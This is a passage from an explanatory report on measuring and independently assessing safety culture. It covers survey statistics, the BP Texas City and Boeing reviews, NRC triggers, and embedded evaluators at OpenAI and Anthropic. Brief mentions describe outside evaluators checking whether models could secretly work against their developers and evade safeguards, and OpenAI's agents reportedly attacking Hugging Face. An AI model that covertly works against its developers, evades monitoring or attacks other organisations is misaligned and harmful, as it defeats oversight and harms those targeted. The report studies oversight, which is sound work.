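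Scores from small groups are also erratic. If one person in a team of ten changes an answer from 5 to 1, the team's average falls by 0.4. By comparison, entire nuclear organisations' scores for confidence in the response to concerns had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 0.32. ONR therefore tells users not to judge individual teams against its industry benchmarks.

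Withholding small teams' results may leave out the people who do the most sensitive work. An AI developer might have six people testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and their answers would never appear separately. The company could combine their answers with those of other testing teams, or interview the six people.

### A team that the average hides

Suppose 1,500 people at a company respond to the statement "I can raise a safety concern without fear", and 1,350 agree. The company's score is 90 per cent. In one 40-member team, 24 people respond and 15 of them agree, so the team's score is 62.5 per cent.

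The team barely affects the company's score. Without it, the score would be 1,335 out of 1,476, or 90.4 per cent. Even if all 24 of its respondents had disagreed, the company would still have scored 89 per cent, so an executive who saw only the overall result would have no reason to suspect a problem in the team.

The team's low score is unlikely to be due to chance. If each respondent had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a score this low would occur about one time in 3,000. A company with sixty teams of this size would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one such score.

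The 16 people who did not answer are a larger source of uncertainty. Their views are unknown, but simple arithmetic gives the lowest and highest scores the full team could have.

| If the 16 silent members would have been | Favourable members | Share of the team |
|---|---|---|
| All unfavourable | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Split like those who answered | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| All favourable | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |

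Even if nobody who skipped the survey was afraid to raise a concern, the team would fall well short of 90 per cent. If all of them were afraid, so would be most of the team. These limits are 40 percentage points apart because 40 per cent of the team did not respond. The gap equals the non-response rate in any survey, so it would be 52 points in the American nuclear survey, where 48 per cent of those invited responded.

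A company that reports 62.5 per cent without comment is assuming that people who didn't respond think like those who did, which may be wrong. Some were probably on holiday or busy, but people who distrust the survey or expect nothing to come of it also have reason to skip it, and the company most needs to hear from them. If 85 per cent of staff elsewhere responded and only 60 per cent of this team did, that difference needs explaining, whatever the team's respondents said. The company can check whether the team had a deadline that week and whether its response rate has fallen since the last survey. It should not try to find out who didn't respond, because that would confirm the fears of anyone who stayed silent out of caution.

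### Whether scores predict safety

Research in other industries suggests that workplaces with better safety-culture scores tend to have somewhat fewer problems. This is a weaker link than Safer Care Victoria claims when it calls safety culture a powerful predictor of patient harm.

The American nuclear survey is one of the better tests because it covered almost a whole industry. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people at 63 sites gave usable answers. The sites made up 97 per cent of the country's operating plants. Morrow and colleagues compared each plant's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Plants with higher scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in both years (correlations of −0.37 and −0.27). They also had fewer chemical impurities in their systems, a sign of careful upkeep (−0.27 and −0.45). Overall scores correlated significantly with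 six of the eleven measures in the first year and seven in the second, always in the expected direction.

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, which here was between 7 and 21 per cent. Most of the variation between plants was therefore unrelated to their survey scores. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 63 plants. The true correlation for shutdowns in 2010 could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57. Workplace accident rates were not significantly correlated with survey scores in either year. Such accidents are rare, and the authors think they may be less closely related to a plant's safety culture than the other measures are.

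At plants where staff were less willing to raise concerns in 2010, the regulator tended to receive more allegations in 2011 (a correlation of −0.38). The correlation within 2010 was weaker and not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that people who won't take a problem to their supervisor eventually take it to the regulator.

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found links of similar size. In two cited by Morrow and colleagues, safety climate and injury rates had average correlations of −0.24 across 11 studies (Beus and colleagues, 2010) and −0.39 across six (Christian and colleagues, 2009). Both figures include a correction for imprecise measurement, which makes the correlations stronger.

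None of these correlations shows that a poor culture caused the problems. The problems may have lowered the scores, since staff may well mark their employer down after an emergency shutdown and a visit from inspectors. Old equipment or a shortage of money could also cause both breakdowns and bad scores. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis helps a little because it separated studies by timing. The average correlation was 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at earlier accidents and 0.35 in six that surveyed people first and counted accidents afterwards. If the link existed only because accidents lowered scores, it should be stronger in the studies that looked back. But six studies are not many, and other research that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. Neal and Griffin followed groups of workers for five years and found that safety climate affected people's motivation and, through it,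 their behaviour. Behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate itself did not.

Morrow and colleagues measured performance a year after the survey, but this does not show whether low scores came before a plant's problems or after them. A plant with serious problems in 2009 could easily have had low scores in 2010 and more problems in 2011. The researchers suggest repeating the survey and collecting several years of performance data to see whether scores change before performance does.

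ONR's *New safety culture model and measure developed for Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2023) claims that the NISCI can predict safety performance, but it uses "predict" in the statistical sense of "is associated with". Survey scores accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how workers rated their organisation's safety performance. The same people gave both sets of answers, so a good or bad mood would have shifted both in the same direction. A better test used ratings by 67 ONR inspectors. Organisations that the inspectors rated highly scored better on all six survey dimensions than those they rated poorly. But the inspectors judged organisations from past experience, and their ratings covered openness with ONR, which is close to a measure of culture.

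Siegl and colleagues did not use accident and incident records. Serious events are rare, organisations count them in different ways, and a site with a healthy reporting culture may record more incidents. An AI developer testing its own survey would have the same difficulty. Outsiders cannot run the test without published scores, and nobody knows whether the nuclear results apply to other industries. For now, a low score is a good reason to look more closely at a team, though it is a poor basis for predicting an accident there.

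### What distorts the answers

Fear of being identified makes people answer too favourably or not at all. The protections described above help only if staff know about them, so the invitation should explain who holds the answers, who will see them and the smallest group the company will report on. The organisers should ask only for the background details they will use. The Canada Energy Regulator suggests that outsiders can get more honest answers where trust is low, though in a close-knit organisation staff may not open up to a stranger. The events people describe in written comments can identify them, and employees of an AI developer will know that a language model could compare their comments with their internal messages. An outside body can keep the original comments and give the company only a summary.

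Coached answers are harder to spot because they look just like good results. A survey's wording has to stay the same from year to year so that results can be compared, which means managers know the questions in advance. A manager might remind the team, a few days beforehand, how much the company has done for safety. Managers can legitimately encourage people to respond, and the organisers of the American survey asked senior managers at each plant to do so. To limit coaching, the company can give managers a fixed announcement to read out and have the outside body send the survey directly to staff. It can also ask about events, such as whether people have held back a safety concern in the past six months. Coaching can improve people's opinions quite easily, but they would have to lie to give a false answer about an event. If a team's score jumps while its anonymous complaints continue as before,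 there is reason to suspect coaching.

Long or frequent questionnaires cause survey fatigue, which leads people to skip the survey or tick the same box throughout. The full NISCI takes up to 20 minutes, so it would take a company with 1,500 staff as much as 500 working hours. ONR requires the full version at first use and then offers versions with 30 and 15 statements, which Siegl and colleagues found to be just as valid, though less informative about what to fix. An organisation can also repeat the questions on a single dimension, such as reporting, after trying to improve it. The Canada Energy Regulator recommends a full assessment of safety culture only every three to five years. Surveying a random sample, as in the American study, would spare most people the effort, but it would leave too few answers from each team in a company where teams are small.

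Bonuses tied to scores give managers a reason to encourage all of these distortions. Suppose the manager of the team of 40 earns a bonus if 70 per cent of respondents agree that they can raise concerns without fear. The team's score is 15 out of 24, or 62.5 per cent. If three of the nine people who disagreed are too busy to respond next time, and nobody else changes their answer, the score rises to 15 out of 21, or 71 per cent. The manager gets the bonus although nobody feels any safer. ONR advises nuclear organisations to include safety communication, consistency and openness in line managers' appraisals. The NISCI measures those same three qualities in line managers, so an appraiser might be tempted to use its scores. It is safer to keep survey scores out of pay and reward managers for fixing the problems a survey uncovers, once someone independent has checked the work.

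## How independent assessors examine a safety culture

A survey can show that a team is reluctant to speak up, but not why. The cause might be a manager who punishes bad news, a warning that got lost in a queue two years ago, or a rumour about why somebody left, and each needs a different remedy. To find the cause, assessors have to talk to people, watch them work and read the organisation's documents. They also need to be independent of the managers whose conduct they are examining.

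### What interviews, observation and records add

The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance* recommends that pipeline companies combine at least three of five methods: questionnaires, document reviews, observation of work, individual interviews and focus groups.

Assessors can compare what leaders claim to value in documents with incident reports and audit results, which show how far the organisation lived up to those claims. Records of past concerns are especially useful. An assessor can take twenty of them and follow each concern from the day somebody raised it, checking who received it, how long a decision took and whether that person ever heard back. This is slow, and the records may make events look more orderly than they were.

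Assessors can also observe an AI developer's meetings, where much of the relevant work takes place. An assessor who sits in on a launch review can note whether the chair asks for contrary evidence before or after announcing the launch date, and what happens when a tester asks for another week. One well-run meeting is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because people behave differently when somebody is watching them.

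In an interview, unlike in a questionnaire, the assessor can ask what happened next. The regulator rates interviews highly but warns that analysing the notes takes a long time and that people can be steered towards the answers the interviewer expects. In focus groups, people build on each other's accounts and often bring up things that no other method reveals. They also defer to whoever is most senior, so it makes sense to keep managers out of groups that include their own staff.

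Assessors then compare results across methods, which researchers call triangulation. Suppose a company's survey shows that most testers feel free to raise concerns, but its records contain no concerns from testers for a year. In interviews, the testers explain that they settle everything in private chats because the official form goes to the launch manager. The survey answers were honest, but a board that saw only the survey would have missed the problem. The regulator treats a gap between what an organisation has written and what it does as evidence about its culture.

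### A nuclear method from start to finish

For more detail, the Canadian regulator refers companies to the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), a manual for nuclear organisations based on the same five methods. Its main steps also suit an independent assessment if outsiders lead it.

The organisation begins by choosing a senior sponsor and a team. The IAEA wants team members from different levels and departments, with help from someone trained in the behavioural sciences. Insiders know the work and its hazards but may share the organisation's blind spots, while outsiders are more neutral but may not understand what they hear. At an AI developer, for example, a psychologist working alone might not realise that a comment like "we reused the old test results" is alarming. The Canadian regulator therefore favours a mixture and advises companies assessing themselves for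 the first time to bring in an expert.

The team next decides what to examine and how, and explains the plan to staff. It collects material with the five methods and analyses the results of each method separately, so that an early survey result does not influence the rest of the analysis.

The IAEA team first describes the culture as it finds it, in themes such as "people treat the launch date as the only real deadline". It then compares those themes with the IAEA's five characteristics of a strong safety culture: people clearly recognise safety as a value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability for safety is clear, safety forms part of every activity, and learning drives safety. An assessor who starts from the standard tends to find only what the standard covers. A checklist might omit the launch-date theme, for instance, even though that theme would explain several of the failures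 the checklist records.

Finally, the team reports to senior managers and then to staff. Quotations and stories make the themes convincing, but they should not reveal who supplied them. The Canadian regulator then wants managers to plan changes at every level, from the board to the workforce, and to allow time for them to take effect.

### The Baker panel and BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP that August to commission an independent panel, while its own inquiry was still under way. BP agreed and appointed James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to chair it. The other ten members included a retired admiral who had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a trade union safety specialist, academics and former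 industry executives.

The panel was asked to examine BP's safety culture and corporate oversight of safety at all five of its American refineries, but not to find the cause of the explosion or assign blame. It concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, rather than on the slips, falls and vehicle accidents that cause most injuries at work.

Panel members visited all five refineries and held public meetings in nearby towns. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to BP's senior managers, and surveyed the workforce at every site. Technical consultants examined how each refinery managed its hazards, so the panel could compare what people said about safety with the state of the plant.

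In its January 2007 report, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. A refinery can prevent falls and vehicle accidents while its pipes corrode, so its injury rate is a poor measure of process safety. The panel also found that head office had given the refineries more initiatives than they could handle, that refinery managers left their posts too soon, and that BP sometimes failed to finish correcting deficiencies it knew about.

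The survey and interviews showed large differences between sites. The panel found that BP had not established a positive, trusting and open environment between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. Cherry Point, in Washington State, did much better. Managers at Texas City already had evidence of problems there, because they had received alarming results from their own survey shortly before the explosion.

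The panel made ten recommendations. It asked for visible leadership on process safety from the top of the company, clear accountability, better auditing, and indicators that would give warning before an accident. It also asked BP's board to appoint an independent monitor, who would report to it annually for at least five years on the company's progress in carrying out the recommendations. BP chose Duane Wilson, who had served on the panel. He knew the findings better than a newcomer would, but he was also judging progress on advice he had helped write.

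In October 2009, while Wilson was still in the post, federal workplace-safety inspectors proposed a penalty of about $87 million against BP, then the largest in their agency's history. They accused the company of hundreds of new violations at Texas City and of failing to correct hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed this and in 2010 agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards. The inspectors were checking equipment against a legal settlement, while Wilson was tracking BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, so they could reach different conclusions without either being wrong. But a board that relied only on its monitor's reports would have had an incomplete picture of the refinery.

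The panel also had no authority to examine the part of BP responsible for the Macondo well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people.

### The expert panel on Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to convene outside experts to review the safety culture and safety management of aircraft makers to which it delegates part of its work. Some Boeing employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries, so they have a reason to fear their managers.

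The panel of 24 started work in early 2023. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, trade unions, universities, airlines and other manufacturers. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, and met employees at six company sites. Their report, published in February 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The best-known finding was a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation. Executives described a commitment to safety that many employees did not recognise in their own work. Staff found the company's safety procedures complicated and constantly changing. Some interviewees, including people who did checks for the FAA, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

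The panel gave Boeing some credit on this last point, because the company had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with it. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. Assessors need both interviews and documents to reach such a finding, because employees can describe their fear of retaliation, but assessors have to read the rules on pay to show that the fear is reasonable.

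A month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The experts had done their fieldwork before the accident and did not investigate it, but it led people to take their report much more seriously. The FAA ordered Boeing to produce an improvement plan within 90 days, and Boeing delivered one in May 2024.

Much less is known about whether the culture has changed. The six measures that Boeing and the FAA announced for tracking the plan cover production, such as hours spent on rework, shortages of parts and employees' proficiency. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, let it resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates, and allowed it to build 42 of the aircraft a month instead of 38. Those decisions suggest that the regulator has more confidence in the factory, but they do not show whether employees now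 expect to be safe when they report a problem. No public study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the panel's interviews, and the panel had no role after it reported.

### What independence requires

BP appointed and paid for the Baker panel, although a federal agency had asked for it. The FAA appointed the Boeing panel because Congress required it to. The Boeing arrangement is stronger because Boeing could not have cancelled the review or chosen friendlier experts, but the FAA had approved the 737 MAX, and its own oversight was also in question. A company can pay for an honest assessment if it fixes the fee in advance and cannot end the contract over an unwelcome finding, though an assessor who hopes for another contract next year poses a greater risk.

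The choice of interviewees matters just as much. In the invented team of 40 testers, 14 would not raise a concern that might delay a launch. An assessor who picks eight testers at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of missing all 14. If the team's manager picks the eight, the selection could easily miss all 14 even if the manager doesn't intend to deceive, because managers tend to suggest articulate people who get on well with them. The assessor therefore needs the full staff list.

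Staff should also be able to approach the assessor without anyone else knowing. A random sample is good at estimating how common a fear is, but it may well miss the one engineer who saw someone switch off a safeguard. She has to come forward herself, and she is unlikely to if the company learns of every conversation with the assessor.

A company's control over publication ranges from a right to correct factual errors, to a right to remove confidential details, to a veto over the whole report. Companies have secrets that outsiders should protect, but the public needs to know whether a company removed something that mattered. An assessor who cannot publish the evidence should therefore at least be free to describe how its absence affects the conclusions.

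### OpenAI's embedded assessors

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

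On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
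| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
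| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

All four tasks concern models and safeguards. None includes asking whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and thezvi points out that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro reports that in the same week California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. None of the four outside groups OpenAI has invited in is assigned to check whether that allegation is true.

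The assessors are not at fault for leaving out work they never agreed to do, but their terms of engagement show how much access to its staff an AI developer will currently give outsiders.

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research's assessors may interview. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who is afraid of her managers therefore cannot speak to Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing.

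Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This rule is sensible for technical questions, because an engineer's recollection of how a model behaved in training is weaker evidence than the training records. In a study of safety culture, however, what employees say is much of the evidence. Under the same rule, an assessor who heard from twenty people that they feared retaliation might have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would learn very little about the fear itself.

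Other terms are more favourable to Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can also explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly compare these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She values interviews because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

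Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessors' teams as well as the staff they meet. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but its complaints about Apollo's access match Apollo's own published terms.

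OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with an outside investigation of the company, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Dismissed employees have reasons to think badly of a former employer, and it is not publicly settled whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, they may do the same damage to assessors' work, because, as thezvi notes, they could discourage anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of speaking frankly to an outsider. The NRC's guidance to nuclear managers rests on the same reasoning and covers even legitimate dismissals.

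OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. The point about standards is fair, and OpenAI gave assessors this access voluntarily. But being able to ask for a particular employee doesn't help when that employee's main condition for talking is that the company doesn't find out.

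Whether assessors should have access to a developer's Slack is a harder question than the critics suggest. Assessors would learn a great deal from how colleagues respond to a warning in ordinary conversation, but staff might stop writing such warnings down if they knew outsiders were reading their messages. A small team also could not read everything. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse their material. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as later writing that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Agents that miss details in technical logs would probably also struggle to recognise sarcasm between colleagues.

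### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given outsiders considerably more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models.

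Under this rule, an Anthropic employee may talk unless the subject is on a list of exceptions, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Apollo requires the employee to be on a list of approved people. Permission to talk does not make a conversation confidential, however. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. It is unclear whether Anthropic has agreed to that. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the safeguards AI companies and evaluators were discussing in early October included having the company's employees watch embedded teams as they work. That might protect trade secrets, but it would ruin interviews about whether staff fear their managers.

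Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may comment publicly on whether the removals were justified. Less established evaluators get less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

A separate METR study shows how much evidence a company can remove from a published assessment, even under fairly good terms. Over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It published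 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster.

That defence would rarely apply to a finding about safety culture, because a rival cannot build a better model from knowing that a third of a testing team expects retaliation. Such a finding could still embarrass a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that autumn, so the agreed categories would need to be narrow enough to exclude embarrassment as a reason.

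METR depends less than most auditors on money from the companies it evaluates. It lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive losing the goodwill of any one company. Accenture, the consultancy whose AI business is also due to embed evaluators at Anthropic, is a more conventional partner. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its chosen assessors, for more than $5 billion,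 but Goodfire turned it down, according to a press report cited by thezvi.

Social ties, like money, can make an assessor less independent. Gyges argues that METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. METR disclosed both facts itself. In an investigation of safety culture, such ties could make an employee more willing to confide in an assessor she knows, or they could make her worry that her manager will hear her story at a social event.

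Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Boeing could not dismiss its panel either, and an Australian bank under a similar regime had to accept an independent reviewer who reported to its regulator. Apollo Research, itself an assessor, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models.

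## Which results should set off a response

In late 2004 Don Parus, who ran BP's Texas City refinery, asked the consultants Telos Group to find out the "brutal facts" about safety there. They surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors and members of the refinery's leadership team, and reported in January 2005. On 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people, which later led to the Baker panel.

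Staff told the consultants Telos that the refinery rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). They named time pressure and understaffing as major causes of accidents. Many described hazards they had pointed out that managers had left in place because "the unit cannot come down now". Workers thought "making money" mattered most to management and "people" least, according to the ISHN trade-press article *BP Refinery Audit Uncovers Widespread Cracks in Safety Culture*. Telos told managers it had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment.

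The leadership team accepted the findings, and Parus wrote that he took responsibility for them. He was also contesting a 25 per cent budget cut that BP's refining executives had ordered for 2005, and he won back less than half of it. In February the refinery's managers presented the Telos findings to two of those executives and asked for another $41 million, but only in the 2006 budget.

On 17 March Parus sent all the site's supervisors a summary of the results, and told them in the same message that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

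By the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the actions arising from its investigations of process-safety incidents. On the day of the explosion, managers let a unit start up with too few staff and faulty instruments. Nobody had done the safety review that BP required before a startup, and people not involved in the startup were still in trailers nearby.

A faster response to the survey might not have prevented the explosion, since BP could hardly have rebuilt ageing equipment in two months. But Telos had warned about understaffing and about people ticking off safety steps without doing them, and both problems recurred in the startup. Within days, managers could probably have arranged an independent check of every startup. Nothing in the CSB's account suggests that anyone had decided beforehand what managers would have to do after such a bad result, so they could believe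 it and still change little.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger limits an organisation's freedom in how it responds to a survey by tying a particular result to a particular step. The result can be a low score, a fall since the last survey, a gap between one group and the rest, or a single answer reporting a serious problem. Any of these can set off a response when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a company has 60 teams with 25 respondents each, and every respondent has an 85 per cent chance of agreeing with the statement "I can raise a safety concern without fear". No team is worse than another, so any alarm about one team's score is due to chance.

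| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: under 70% of a team agree | Teams in a bad state, even if they always have been | A steep fall that stops above 70% | One or two teams |
| Fall: a team drops 10 points or more | Deterioration from a good score | Teams that have always been afraid; slow declines | Nine or ten teams |
| Gap: a team is 20 points or more below the company | Local trouble that the average hides | Fear that is equally common everywhere | One team every two surveys |
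| Grave answer: anyone reports retaliation | A rare, serious event | People too frightened to report it | 15 reports, if 1% of staff misread the question |

A fixed level is the easiest trigger to explain, and it works on a company's first survey. The 70 per cent mark that the Future of Life Institute uses would catch most bad teams. A team whose members each had a 60 per cent chance of agreeing would score below it about 85 times in 100. But a fixed level ignores whether a score is rising or falling. A team that drops from 95 to 75 per cent would not trigger a response, even though the number of people who feel safe has fallen by about a fifth.

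A trigger based on change would catch that team. Texas City had a suitable measure outside its survey, the number of leaks and other escapes of material, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The CSB says BP tracked this number but did not manage it, which is roughly what happens when a measure has no trigger.

Small teams' scores are erratic, though, and three changed answers out of 25 move a score by 12 points. The table is based on independent samples, so there would be fewer false alarms if the same people answered again and mostly kept their views. Even so, this trigger is better suited to large departments and the whole company. With 1,500 respondents, chance would produce a fall of three points only about once in a hundred surveys. Each result needs comparing with the first survey as well as the previous one, because a department that scores 90, then 82, then 74 per cent has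 fallen 16 points without dropping ten between any two consecutive surveys.

The gap trigger is the most likely to identify a frightened team in a company where most staff are content, but it doesn't work where everybody is frightened. At Texas City, senior contractors described the hazards as forcefully as BP's own staff did, so comparing the two groups might have revealed little. Levels of seniority are also worth comparing, since the outside experts found a wide gap between executives and staff at Boeing. A company should avoid a rule of investigating the lowest-scoring team, because some team always comes last. Such a rule would single out a team even if the whole company were healthy, and would overlook all the other teams if the problems were widespread.

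Serious allegations need different treatment because a single one is enough to warrant a response. If an employee writes that her manager demoted a colleague for delaying a launch, average scores will not show it. But questions about rare events attract mistaken answers, and some people will use them to describe an ordinary quarrel. The first step must therefore harm nobody if the report is wrong. Sending investigators to the employee's team of ten could expose her, so the company can instead invite everyone in the department to speak to an outside investigator.

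If the company in the example used the level and gap triggers for teams, and the fall trigger only for larger groups, it would have one or two false alarms per survey, plus any mistaken reports of retaliation. That number would be acceptable if each alarm led to a few days of reading comments and talking to people, but not if each led to a manager's suspension.

### How the American nuclear regulator grades its response

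The NRC's triggers vary with the seriousness of the problem, but they apply to inspection findings rather than survey scores. A finding is a specific failure by the plant, such as a missed test. Inspectors rate each finding on a scale from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red (high). The NRC also tags findings with "cross-cutting aspects", which are work habits, such as complacency, that could cause trouble anywhere in the plant. The NRC and the industry use the same terms for these tags, so a plant's managers and inspectors should mean the same thing by them.

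The aspects belong to three areas: human performance, how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual its staff follow, sets a count for each area.

| Area | Findings needed for a "theme" |
|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 in a year |
| Finding and fixing problems | 12 in a year |
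| Freedom to raise concerns | 1 in 18 months |

Twenty lapses in human performance may reflect a bad year at a large plant. There is good reason to set a much lower threshold for cases of staff being unable to speak up, because one confirmed case casts doubt on everything else inspectors hear there.

A theme that appears in three assessment letters in a row becomes a "cross-cutting issue". The NRC looks for themes at mid-year and at the end of the year, so this would normally take a year or more. If an issue persists, the NRC can ask the company to assess its safety culture. Under the NRC's manual, the company's own employees may do an "independent" assessment if they have no authority over the areas they examine and have never been responsible for them. A "third-party" assessment requires people from outside the company.

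The NRC becomes more involved as a plant's overall performance worsens. It sorts plants into five columns, from those that need only routine inspection to those whose performance is unacceptable. For a plant in the fourth column, NRC inspectors evaluate a third-party assessment obtained by the company, then carry out their own, with a scope that depends on what they have found. The fourth column is a late point at which to start examining culture closely. In a review of its own programme, the NRC recommended letting its staff evaluate culture independently at plants in the second column if circumstances warranted it.

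Triggers based on counts also depend on how closely inspectors look. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with other changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. New screening rules will also mean fewer written findings of very low significance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justifies the changes by citing 25 years of improving performance. But a plant whose habits stayed the same would now receive fewer tags and be less likely to reach the thresholds of 20 or 12. An AI developer that counted incident reports would have the same problem if it shrank the team that wrote them.

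An earlier edition of the NRC's guidance treats tags only as possible signs of a weak culture. The NRC can also act without any count of tags. When allegations, interviews and inspections suggest that staff are afraid to speak up, it can send the company a chilling-effect letter. In the letter, the NRC states publicly that it believes a chilled work environment exists and asks what the company will do about it. The letter is a request and carries no fine.

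### Watts Bar

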